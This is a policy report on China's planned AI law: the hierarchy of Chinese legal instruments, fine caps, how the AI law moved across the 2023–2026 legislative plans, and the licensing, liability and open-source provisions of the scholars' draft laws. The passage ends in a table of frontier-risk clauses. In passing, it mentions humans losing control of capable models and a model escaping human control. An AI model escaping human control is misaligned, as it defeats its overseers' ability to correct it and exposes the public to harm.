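# China's planned AI law, the Cybersecurity Law amendment and the targeted rules in its place

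## How are AI rules made in China, and what does a legislative plan promise?

China has no single national statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Ministries and agencies regulate the technology through separate binding rules, each aimed at one kind of service or harm and backed by a few general statutes on data and cybersecurity. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law on its yearly agenda in 2023 and 2024 but no longer named it in 2025. In 2026 it called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for AI, which may mean one statute or a coordinated body of laws. The significance of these rules and plans depends on what a rule's rank allows it to do and how binding a place on a legislative plan is.

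### The ranks of Chinese law

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), meets in full once a year. Its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most statutes. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of precedence. Statutes rank directly below the constitution, followed by administrative regulations, which the State Council adopts and the premier signs. Most AI-specific rules are departmental rules, which are issued by a ministry, a commission or another national agency and rank below both statutes and administrative regulations.

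The people's congresses of provinces and cities can pass local regulations for their own territory, but these rank below national laws and administrative regulations. Shanghai has one to promote its AI industry. According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, several NPC deputies argued in 2025 that local regulations rank too low to deal with a technology used across regional borders, and gave this as a reason for a national AI law.

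Departmental rules and local regulations have no fixed ranking. If they conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council can decide on its own to apply the local regulation, but it must refer the matter to the NPC Standing Committee if it favors the departmental rule. Departmental rules rank equally with one another. When a subject falls under several departments, they must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation. AI often falls under several departments. For example, the science and industry ministries and other authorities jointly issued the 2023 measures on ethics review, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025), an overview from an association of privacy professionals.

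Policy documents and technical standards rank below all of these. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of 70% AI penetration in key sectors by 2027, but it is a programme for government and places no legal duty on companies. Companies must meet mandatory standards, such as GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content. Recommended standards are voluntary unless a binding rule or a contract requires them.

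A rule's legal rank limits what it can contain. The National People's Congress reserved some subjects for statutes, including crimes and their punishment, any restriction of personal freedom, and the "basic civil system", which would probably cover a new scheme of liability for harm from AI. It also barred departments from reducing the rights of people or companies, adding to their obligations, or expanding their own powers without a basis in a statute, an administrative regulation, or a State Council decision or order. An agency that wants to require something new of AI developers therefore needs such a basis, and even a short AI provision in a statute may provide it.

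### What penalties can a departmental rule create?

The limits on punishment are more exact. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets them for sanctions that officials, rather than criminal courts, impose.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Penalties it may create by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | NPC or its Standing Committee | Any, including detention |
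| Administrative regulation | State Council | Any except those restricting personal freedom |
| Local regulation | Local people's congresses | Any except those restricting personal freedom or revoking a business licence |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and national agencies | Warning, notice of criticism, capped fine |
| Policy document or standard | Various bodies | None |

The State Council caps the fines that departmental rules may set in its *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on how to apply the Administrative Penalty Law. A departmental rule on a matter that no statute or administrative regulation yet covers may set a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (a little under $15,000), and the fine may not exceed what higher law imposes for similar conduct. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan where the violation concerns people's lives and health or financial security and has caused harm.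 Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. These fines are meant as a stopgap, so a department that needs to keep them should promptly ask for a statute or an administrative regulation if the matter calls for higher law.

A statute has no such cap. Its drafters can provide for a fine of any size, an order to stop business, the loss of a licence or detention. The cap applies to departmental rules only where higher law sets no penalty. Where a statute already penalises some conduct, a department may specify the details within the kinds and range of penalty that the statute allows. IAPP lists business suspension and the revocation of permits among the possible consequences of breaking the AI labelling rules. A departmental rule could not create either by itself, so those sanctions have to rest on a statute or an administrative regulation. A fine of 200,000 yuan is negligible for a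 large AI company, and the penalties serious enough to influence one come from higher law.

### The bodies that write and enforce the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services, and providers register many algorithms and models with it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency and drafts bills on markets and investment, such as the pending changes to the price and tendering laws. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and telecommunications and contributes to the rules on AI ethics.

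The Ministry of Justice is the State Council's legal department and coordinates the cabinet's legislative work. It also leads the drafting of some important bills, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, a report from a government briefing in May 2026. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who carry out administrative detention. It is also working with the CAC and the industry ministry to revise the general measures on internet information services.

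### From draft to statute

A government bill usually starts in one or more ministries. The State Council approves the draft and sends it to the NPC Standing Committee. For comprehensive or fundamental statutes, which could include a broad AI law, the legislature's own committees may organise the drafting instead. The Communist Party oversees the whole process. In its annual legislative work plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the Standing Committee undertook to refer major legislative matters to the Party's central leadership for instructions.

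The Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's inner leadership, decides whether a government bill goes on the agenda. The bill then normally gets three readings, each at a separate session. At the first, the sponsor explains the draft and members discuss it in groups. At the second, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee reports on its revisions and on the main issues. At the third, the committee reports the results of the deliberation and members debate the revised text, which passes if a majority of all members vote for it. After a session, the Standing Committee publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise.

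Three readings typically take six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature. Two are enough if the parties largely agree. One is enough in an emergency, or if a bill has broad agreement and is either narrow or only amends part of an existing law. Adding an article to an existing law is therefore procedurally much easier than passing a new one. If serious disagreement holds up a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end deliberation on it.

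### What a place on a plan is worth

The Standing Committee has adopted five-year legislative plans since 1993 and annual ones since 2008. The State Council approves its own annual plan, which has to fit with the Standing Committee's. Both plans for 2026 came out on 11 May, more than four months into the year they cover (Xinhua, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026*, 2026).

Both plans have tiers. The State Council's plan, as translated in the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 bills to submit to the NPC Standing Committee during the year and names the agencies responsible for drafting each. It lists another 28 as "prepared for submission", without naming drafters. The preface mentions broader topics for legislation, including AI, without giving bill titles. The Standing Committee's own plan lists 15 bills for continued review, three of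 them marked as already passed, and 19 for a first reading. Its third tier, preparatory projects, contains named bills and then subjects such as online violence and the healthy development of AI. For these, the responsible bodies are to press on with research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review as circumstances allow.

The top tier is a fairly good forecast. *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, counted 16 bills scheduled for submission in 2025, four of which were still pending and carried over into 2026. Those four tended to be the difficult ones. The road traffic bill, for example, has to adapt a statute written for human drivers to self-driving vehicles.

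A preparatory listing means much less. NPC Observer's *March 2025* (2025), a newsletter on that year's agenda, described such "backup projects" as most likely not coming up for review within the year. Some stay in preparation for years. The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), the annex to its 2023 plan, listed bills on telecommunications, pharmacists and broadcasting as in preparation, and all three were still in preparation in 2026.

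Five-year plans show a similar pattern. The current plan, from September 2023, has 79 projects in Category I, for bills whose conditions are "relatively ripe", 51 in the lower-priority Category II, and about a dozen topics in Category III. NPC Observer (2023) found that the two previous legislatures had reviewed, though not necessarily passed, about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of their Category II projects. Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, called the current plan "aspirational and guiding in nature" and open to adjustment.

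Bills can drop off these plans and later return. NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People’s Republic of China* traces the clearest case. The law was in the five-year plan of 1993, was left out of the next three, and returned in 2013. On the annual plans, it was a backup project from 2016 to 2018, moved up in 2019, was dropped in 2020, came back as a backup in 2021, was dropped again in 2022 and returned in 2023. The bill had its first reading in April 2024, and the Standing Committee adopted it at its third in September 2025.

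In the meantime, the nuclear industry was governed by statutes on nuclear safety and radioactive pollution, along with regulations and departmental rules, as China Daily's *New law strengthens China's atomic energy oversight* noted. In 2018 the Ministry of Justice complained that these rules mostly ranked low in the legal hierarchy, formed no complete system and left many gaps, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2024). Advocates of an AI law make much the same complaint about the existing AI rules.

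A more recent example is the law on activities in Antarctica, one of seven unfinished projects that the Standing Committee left out of its 2023 five-year plan. By 2026 the committee was reviewing the bill. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, gave similar examples in a 2025 commentary that Geopolitechs translated. The Stamp Tax Law and the amendment of the Company Law did not appear on every annual plan, and the State Council repeatedly added its regulation on protecting minors online to its plans and removed it again before adopting it.

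Zhang was arguing that the AI law's disappearance in 2025 was not a retreat, and so chose examples of laws that were eventually enacted. The real estate tax law, which was dropped from the five-year plan along with the Antarctic bill, has not been enacted and is also absent from the Standing Committee's 2026 plan. A law's removal from a plan, or a vague mention in one, is therefore only weak evidence of whether it will be enacted.

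### Frontier risk and the harms most AI rules address

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI models. It may come from misuse, such as using a model to mount a major cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or from humans losing control of the model.

Most Chinese AI rules address other harms: illegal or false content, breaches of privacy, discriminatory pricing, and synthetic media that viewers mistake for real. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, a legal directory's overview, describes the overarching aim as a "clean and bright" cyberspace. Enforcement has had a similar focus. When Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties against generative AI services in mid-2025, the examples reported by Geopolitechs included a voice cloned without consent, instructions for exposing private information,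 and pornographic or violent images.

The two kinds of risk call for action at different points. Content and consumer harms arise when a service reaches the public, so it makes sense to regulate the service. China's generative AI measures therefore exempt research, development and internal use, while public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their models. A dangerous capability can exist as soon as a developer has trained the model, before anyone outside the company uses it. Someone may steal the model, staff may misuse it, or the developer may release it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Deleting a post or fining a provider afterwards can limit the damage from bad content, but neither would do much about a released pathogen. The categories overlap in places. For example, a filter that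 stops a public chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is a content control that also reduces a frontier risk.

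## When did the AI law enter, leave and return to the official agenda?

China's leaders called for legal rules on AI several years before the State Council listed an AI law. The government's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan set 2025 as the target date for a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies. The 2021 plan for building the rule of law in China also called for timely research on AI law. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee decided to improve the mechanisms for developing and governing generative AI and to establish a regulatory system for AI safety. Zhang Linghan, the law professor whose 2025 commentary Geopolitechs translated, cited all three documents as signs of a consistent policy.

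None of these goals requires a single statute. Ministries could meet the 2017 target with departmental rules, standards and ethics guidelines, and by 2025 they had issued some of each. The yearly legislative plans are better evidence of whether China intended to pass an AI law. They repeatedly use the phrase 健康发展, which English translations give as either "healthy" or "sound" development.

| Year | State Council's plan | NPC Standing Committee's plan |
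|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 June: "draft AI law" (人工智能法草案), in preparation | 29 May: no AI law |
| 2024 | 9 May: draft AI law again, in preparation | 8 May: projects on the "healthy development" of AI, preparatory tier |
| 2025 | 14 May: no AI law in the lists; the main text has "advance" legislative work for AI's healthy development | 14 May: same topic, same tier |
| 2026 | 11 May: no AI law in the lists; the main text has "accelerate" comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development | 11 May: same topic, same tier |

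### 2023 and 2024: a named bill, in preparation

The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan on 6 June, with the AI law in the lower of two tiers. The annex gave a numbered list of 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit (拟提请) to the NPC Standing Committee, and named the agencies drafting each. A single sentence then listed 34 more that it was preparing to submit (预备提请), without numbers or drafters. The AI law came 25th in that sentence, between a bill on broadcasting and one on pharmacists.

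Several English-language reports treated the bill as due in 2023. *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, said the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (Feng, 2023), in the South China Morning Post, put it among more than 50 measures up for review. The State Council's two tiers add up to 51, so the newspaper had probably combined them. *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, made the same mistake about the 2024 plan. Caixin Global's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) more carefully described the entry as "preparing a draft".

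The mistake is easy to make because both Chinese phrases refer to submitting a bill for review. It makes the government appear to have missed deadlines in 2023 and 2024 before dropping the bill, although it had not set any deadlines.

The legislature had not committed to an AI law. The Standing Committee had published its own legislative plan for 2023 eight days before the State Council. According to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023), the only truly new project among the bills for first review was a law on patriotic education. The ten new laws on the backup list included laws on telecommunications and cybercrime, but none on AI. The committee did leave room for unlisted bills in a few areas, including cybersecurity governance.

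The Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan of September 2023 mentions AI, but none of its 130 projects is an AI law. A clause at the end of Category I allows for further bills or decisions that might be needed to advance the "healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the translation by NPC Observer (2023), and says the Standing Committee would schedule these "at the appropriate time". The same clause covers national defence, regional development and several other broad subjects. The plan does name two projects close to AI, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law (the last project in Category I) and a law to promote the digital economy (in Category II).

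The Standing Committee carried the phrase over into its plan for 2024, released on 8 May, according to NPC Observer (2024). *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (NPC Standing Committee, 2024) lists projects on internet governance and the healthy development of AI in the preparatory tier, but there was still no bill with a title.

A day later, the State Council issued a plan with 21 bills for submission, by the National Law Review's (2024) count. The plan listed the draft AI law separately, again as a "preparatory project" (Geopolitechs, 2024). Zhang also described both the 2023 and the 2024 entries as preparatory. In 2024, the cabinet was therefore preparing a named AI law, while the legislature had listed AI only as a subject for legislation. The legislature's staff nevertheless discussed such a law in public. In July, Wang Hongyu, who headed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative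 Affairs Commission, gave a keynote speech on AI legislation at a conference in Beijing.

### 2025: the State Council drops the name

The State Council published its next plan on 14 May 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025). The lists attached to the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) contain 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, none of which is an AI law. AI appears only in the main text, in one sentence at the end of the paragraph on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, or "advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI".

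The sentence was new for the State Council, but the legislature had been using its key phrase since 2023. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), released the same day, kept AI in the preparatory tier with the same wording as the year before. In 2025 the State Council gave up its own named bill and adopted the legislature's vaguer language. Zhang noted that the two plans now echoed each other. The change was probably deliberate, since the Party's Central Committee had approved the State Council's plan, according to the General Office's accompanying notice.

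Bills often move on and off these plans, but few disappeared as the AI law did. Allowing for small changes of title, ten of the 34 bills the State Council was preparing in 2023 had moved up to its list for submission by 2025, and 13 were still in preparation. Another eight had reached the Standing Committee's lists of bills for review in 2024 or 2025. The other three had disappeared by name without reaching those lists: the AI law, the pharmacists law and an amendment on animal and plant quarantine. Of these, only the pharmacists law was back on both bodies' preparatory lists in 2026.

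In October 2025, after the AI law had disappeared from the agenda, the legislature's Standing Committee passed an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that included an article on AI. The committee had listed the amendment for first reading in its 2024 and 2025 plans.

### 2026: from "research" to "comprehensive legislation"

The first official statements of 2026 were cautious. On 9 March, Zhao Leji presented the Standing Committee's annual work report to the full NPC. Global Times (2026) reported that the committee said it would strengthen legislative research on AI and other fields (加强人工智能等领域立法研究). It made firmer commitments to enact laws on cross-border corruption and the rights of overseas Chinese, and planned first readings of both that year. Xu Anbiao, a committee member, told the newspaper that AI legislation was a difficult problem worldwide and that lawmakers had to balance regulation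 and protection.

Three days later, Justice Minister He Rong promised to accelerate research on legislation for AI and the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The Chinese wording reported by the Taiwanese news site UDN, in *大陸司法部長：將加快研究AI、低空經濟等領域立法*, again used a weaker verb for AI than for other work. The ministry would "research" AI legislation but "revise" the Road Traffic Safety Law and "formulate" airspace regulations. Even the firmer promises were not fully reliable, since the airspace regulations were still only in preparation when the State Council published its plan two months later.

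The 11 May plan went further on AI than the minister had. The State Council undertook to improve AI governance and to 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法, which the National Law Review translated as accelerating "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". Since 2025, the State Council had changed "advance" to "accelerate" and added "comprehensive" (综合性). It also promised faster work on legislation to protect the "common elements" of AI, such as data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property and supply chains, and on legislation to regulate important uses of AI.

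All this is in the plan's main text, which the National Law Review calls the preface. According to Mondaq's *2026년 입법 업무 계획 발표* (2026), a summary in Korean, the passage is in the part on science, technology and culture, much as it was in 2025. No bill in the plan's lists has AI in its title, nor does any of the 24 administrative regulations due for adoption or revision, or any of the dozens in preparation. The lists do include some related subjects, such as a cybercrime law and a revision of the measures on internet information services.

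The legislature's position had barely changed. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) keeps the AI entry in the same tier and with the same wording as in 2024 and 2025, without the State Council's new adjective.

The Ministry of Justice returned to the subject on 27 May, at a briefing on the rule of law. Huanqiu quoted Vice Minister Wu Zeng as saying that the government would "accelerate the study and advancement" (加快研究推进) of comprehensive AI legislation. The State Council's sentence of 11 May did not include the word "study" (研究), so the ministry's version was slightly weaker. Global Times' English-language report, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), omitted "study" and said only that China would "accelerate legislation". Because the ministry coordinates the cabinet's legislative work, its wording suggests that officials were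 still deciding what to draft.

The NDRC was probably the first to use the law's name again, at its press conference on 31 July, where its spokesman Jiang Yi discussed the progress of Chinese AI companies. The technology news site IT Home headlined its report *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), or "NDRC will speed up the legislative process for the AI Law", and put the law's name in the marks that Chinese writers use for titles of laws. *让AI跑得既快又稳！国家发展改革委：加快人工智能法立法进程* (2026), which Sina Finance republished from the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, also names an AI law but omits the marks. The journalists may have shortened what the agency announced, but two newsrooms used the same name on the same day, so it probably came from the NDRC.

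On 3 November the NDRC held another press conference, on the 2026–2030 five-year plan, and promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法) on AI, according to the business news outlet Caixin in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency had returned to the State Council's phrase and added "foundational".

### One statute or a body of laws?

The Chinese term for "comprehensive legislation" can mean either a single statute or a coordinated body of laws, because 立法 means both "lawmaking" and "legislation" and has no plural form.

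The State Council's wording suggests that "comprehensive legislation" meant a single law. The State Council promised this first and then, after a semicolon, legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. If "comprehensive legislation" meant the whole body of AI laws, the second promise would largely repeat the first. The State Council more likely meant a general law with more specific ones alongside it. A year earlier, Zhang had described much the same arrangement, with a dedicated law at the top supported by laws on AI's elements and on particular sectors. Zhang also thought that some questions, such as AI's legal status and liability for harm, needed a unified law.

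The NDRC's statements also point to a single law. The agency apparently named one in July, and the two adjectives it used in November appear in the Legislation Law, where they describe an individual bill.

Legal scholars seem to use the word in a similar way. Legal Daily, a newspaper covering law and politics, interviewed two of them about the May plans in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, contrasted comprehensive legislation with China's current method of regulating one field at a time. He expected a unified AI law at the end of that process, "when conditions are in place". Dai Xin of Peking University wanted the legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework that would identify the values and interests everyone in the industry must consider, and settle who decides what and by which procedure.

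There is also evidence for the broader reading. In its 2024 plan, the Standing Committee called for research on a "comprehensive law" (综合性法律) on finance, which presumably led to the Financial Law it scheduled for first reading the next year. The word 法律 refers to statutes, so it made clear that the committee meant a law. For AI, the State Council used the looser term 立法 ("legislation"), although it had written "AI law" in 2023 and 2024.

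When the State Council promises legislation, the result need not be a statute, as the example of foreign investment by Chinese companies shows. In 2025 the State Council promised to "advance legislation" on such investment (推进对外投资立法), in a sentence very like the one on AI and likewise without an entry in the lists. In 2026 the subject got a numbered entry and three drafting agencies, but as an administrative regulation. A regulation on AI would come into force faster than a law because the State Council can adopt one without the legislature, but it could do less than a statute.

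On balance, the wording makes a general AI law supplemented by more specific rules more likely than a programme with no central statute, particularly since July. But the evidence is mainly an adjective, a semicolon and press reports of two NDRC briefings. The plans themselves carry more authority, and neither the State Council nor the Standing Committee has named an AI law in any plan since 2024.

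Even if officials do mean a single statute, "accelerate" need not mean that it will come soon. Zhi said that the right time for a comprehensive law would depend on how well lawmakers understood the technology, its uses in industry and the existing rules. For the next three to five years, he recommended working on gaps in the rules on data, liability and several other matters. He also wanted to move the algorithm filing and security assessment requirements from departmental rules into higher-ranking law at a suitable time. All of this could happen with or without a unified AI law. This was Zhi's own opinion, not official policy, but the Standing Committee's preparatory listing is compatible with a timetable that long.

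### No official draft and no plan for 2027 yet

The government is not known to have published a draft of the law. If the Standing Committee and the State Council keep to their recent schedule, they will publish their plans for 2027 in about May 2027. In each of the past three years, the Standing Committee's leaders approved the coming year's plan in principle in December, revised it in April and released it in May. The State Council also published its plans in May.

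The current legislature's term ends in 2028. At the usual pace of three readings, an AI bill would probably need its first reading by the autumn of 2027 to pass before the term ends. This is not a strict deadline, because a new legislature can take over unfinished bills. The current one inherited 17 from its predecessor.

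## What would the scholars' draft AI laws require?

China has no official draft AI law, and the most detailed proposals are unofficial ones by legal scholars. Two groups have written complete drafts. The Model AI Law, from a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), would require companies to get a licence before developing the riskiest kinds of AI. The Scholars' Draft, by Zhang Linghan and six colleagues, has no licensing system of its own. It would place extra duties on "critical AI" and exempt free and open-source AI altogether.

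### The drafters and their standing

A research group at CASS, a state research institution, published version 1.0 of the Model Law in August 2023, the month China's generative AI measures took effect, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* noted. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, arranged the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023).

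The group had grown by the time it released version 2.0 on 16 April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). They added detail on open-source AI and intellectual property, Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported. The latest version, 3.0, came out in several languages on 28 June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 drafters, beginning with Zhou Hui of CASS.

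The Scholars' Draft is an academic proposal by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), not a bill. They published it on 16 March 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Six of the seven drafters teach at universities, and the other, Cheng Ying, is an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. English-language sources can make the text look more official than it is. The introduction to the translation describes it as a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI law, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a policy database, gives its status as "proposed".

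Members of the two groups have worked together. Later in 2024, Zhou Hui joined six of the seven scholars who wrote the Scholars' Draft in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a set of essays arguing that an AI law was both necessary and feasible.

In October 2026 four research bodies, including Zhejiang University's law school, issued a third draft, "Zhejiang University version 1.0". Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduced it with three questions about copyright and harm to individuals, not frontier risk: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is liable for a language model's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence and obtain a remedy.

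In 2025 Quan Heng and other deputies to the NPC, China's legislature, also proposed an AI law with four risk classes. Its other main elements, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, are support for innovation, a way to assess AI's ethical impact, clear legal duties from development to use, and international cooperation. The proposal is only an outline and lacks the detail a company would need to follow it. Legal Daily put the deputies' call for a law on its front page on 17 June, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*.

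Officials may borrow from any of these texts or from none. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reasonably treats the academic proposals as a sign of where legislation might go. But they are better evidence of what Chinese specialists, some of whom advise the government, consider workable.

### The Model Law's negative list

Version 1.0 of the Model Law would require a licence to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list", which a new national regulator would draw up and update periodically. Providers of all other AI would only have to register it. China already uses a negative list for foreign investment.

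Article 23 would require the regulator to consider how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. The article names no technologies and sets no threshold of computing power, so the regulator could list every large model or none. These criteria fit theft and misuse well but loss of control less well, because a model that escapes human control could do harm without any attacker or illegal user.

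The licence requirement in Article 24 covers research and development as well as release. It is the strongest clause on frontier risk in either full text, because officials could stop a dangerous project before training began. An applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must have specialists in safety and human supervision, emergency procedures suited to the risks, and technical measures that keep the AI safe and controllable. It must also submit a safety assessment report. The regulator has 10 working days to check the papers and another 45 days to decide, and it may extend the decision period by 10 days.

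A licence would have a limited term and scope. Under Article 29, a company must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk. Developers improve large models constantly, so a strict regulator might demand a new licence for each major upgrade. After a major safety incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties, the regulator may suspend the licence and order corrections. It may revoke the licence if the company does not make the corrections in time or has another incident or penalty.

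The controls on unlisted AI are much weaker. A provider can launch the service first, then must file its contact details, a description of the product and its algorithms, and a safety self-assessment within 10 working days. The authorities check that the filing is complete and issue a number.

Developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, have further duties even if their models are not on the list. Under Article 43, they must manage safety risks, stop serving businesses that seriously break the law, and publish an annual social responsibility report. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. Version 1.0 does not define a foundation model or exempt small ones. By version 2.0, developers also had to provide adequate resources for managing safety risks, according to IAPP's *Navigating AI's uncharted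 waters*.

The drafters kept the negative list through two rounds of revision. Their summaries in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) and in the record for version 3.0 both describe licensing and registration based on it.

### Critical AI in the Scholars' Draft

Under Article 49 of the Scholars' Draft, developers and providers need a licence only where another statute or an administrative regulation requires one. The draft itself requires closer supervision of critical AI.

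Under Article 50, this category includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that have reached a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use. Other statutes and administrative regulations could add other types.

Zhang and colleagues did not set the levels for foundation models or specify whether a model must reach all three to count as critical AI. If it must, a model cannot qualify until the public is using it, because an unreleased model has no scale of use. Officials could avoid this problem by treating any one of the three as sufficient.

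Officials would identify critical AI and notify the provider, which would have seven working days to register. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to plan and build safeguards alongside the system, warn users of risks and keep an emergency plan. They would also need a dedicated safety unit with a named head, whose contact details they would have to publish. At least once a year, they would have to assess the system's risks, fix the problems they find and report to the authorities. The authorities would carry out random inspections, run emergency drills and commission outside audits when necessary.

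These duties are extensive, but a company could fulfil all of them without asking anyone's permission to train or release a model.

### Regulators, liability and fines

The Model Law would create a National AI Office to manage both AI development and regulation. The Scholars' Draft would keep the present arrangement, in which each State Council department supervises AI in its own field, and add a coordination mechanism and an expert committee. A single office could build up the skills to judge the most capable models, and developers would know whom to call in an emergency. But China would have to set it up first, and the office would be promoting the same industry it licensed. Keeping supervision with the departments would be quicker to introduce, but a general-purpose model doesn't fall within any one department's field.

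Both texts make it easier for victims to win civil claims. Under version 1.0, a developer or provider that has failed in its legal duties must pay for harm to personal rights and interests unless it can prove it was not at fault. The Scholars' Draft places this burden of proof only on providers of critical AI. Other providers are liable if they have failed in their duties. Victims may also claim punitive damages in serious cases where someone knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing.

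When a product built on another company's foundation model causes harm, Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft places liability first on those who develop, provide or use the product. The foundation model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known of their illegal activity and failed to act.

The maximum fines far exceed the usual 100,000 yuan cap on fines under departmental rules. Both texts allow fines of up to 1 million yuan for a company that refuses to correct a violation. For serious violations, version 1.0 allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, while the Scholars' Draft allows up to 50 million yuan or 5%. Neither text makes clear whether the higher figure applies. For a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan, 4% would be 400 million yuan and 5% would be 500 million yuan.

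In serious cases, both drafts also let officials suspend a company's business, have its business licence revoked, and fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each. The Scholars' Draft adds a temporary ban on holding senior posts. Both drafts offer leniency to companies with effective compliance programmes, and the leniency can extend to criminal penalties.

The Model Law sets a separate penalty of up to 4% of revenue for unlicensed work on listed AI. Two cross-references in version 1.0 are wrong, at least in DigiChina's translation. The clause on unlicensed work cites Article 32, which deals with questions from the public, instead of Article 24. The general fine covers Articles 34 to 51, so it omits the duty in Article 33 to test AI before release.

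### How the drafts treat open-source AI

Version 1.0 encourages open-source platforms but gives their developers no exemption. Under Version 2.0, anyone who offers open-source AI free of charge and with transparency can be exempt from legal liability, according to IAPP. Providers that follow a national compliance system and take matching safety measures may also have their liability reduced or waived. Version 2.0 also proposes tax incentives and a foundation for open-source AI. The next update recommends clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025).

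The Scholars' Draft goes further and, in Article 95, excludes free and open-source AI from the law entirely, along with scientific research and personal use. It makes no exception for critical AI or very capable models. The EU's AI Act also gives open-source developers exemptions, but withdraws them for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a class that starts at 10^25 computing operations in training.

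Chinese courts have since moved some way towards the drafters' position on liability. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on applying existing law to AI disputes, summarised in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*. The guidance divides liability among those who develop, provide and build on open-source software, and expressly allows for exemptions. It affects who pays after harm has occurred but, unlike Article 95, does not exempt anyone from safety duties before release.

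### The clauses that bear on frontier risk

Few clauses in either draft mention catastrophic harm, but several would apply to it. Most of these depend on how officials have classified a model, so the table shows when each one applies.

| Subject | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Security testing before any AI goes into use or on the market (Art. 33); safety evaluation during development for listed AI (Art. 42) | Risk assessment before anyone provides a product or service, and again after significant changes (Art. 42) |
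| Monitoring | Risk monitoring for all AI (Art. 34); an outside supervisory body for all foundation models (Art. 43) | Regular checks for vulnerabilities, and logs, for all AI (Art. 41); yearly assessment for critical AI (Art. 54) |
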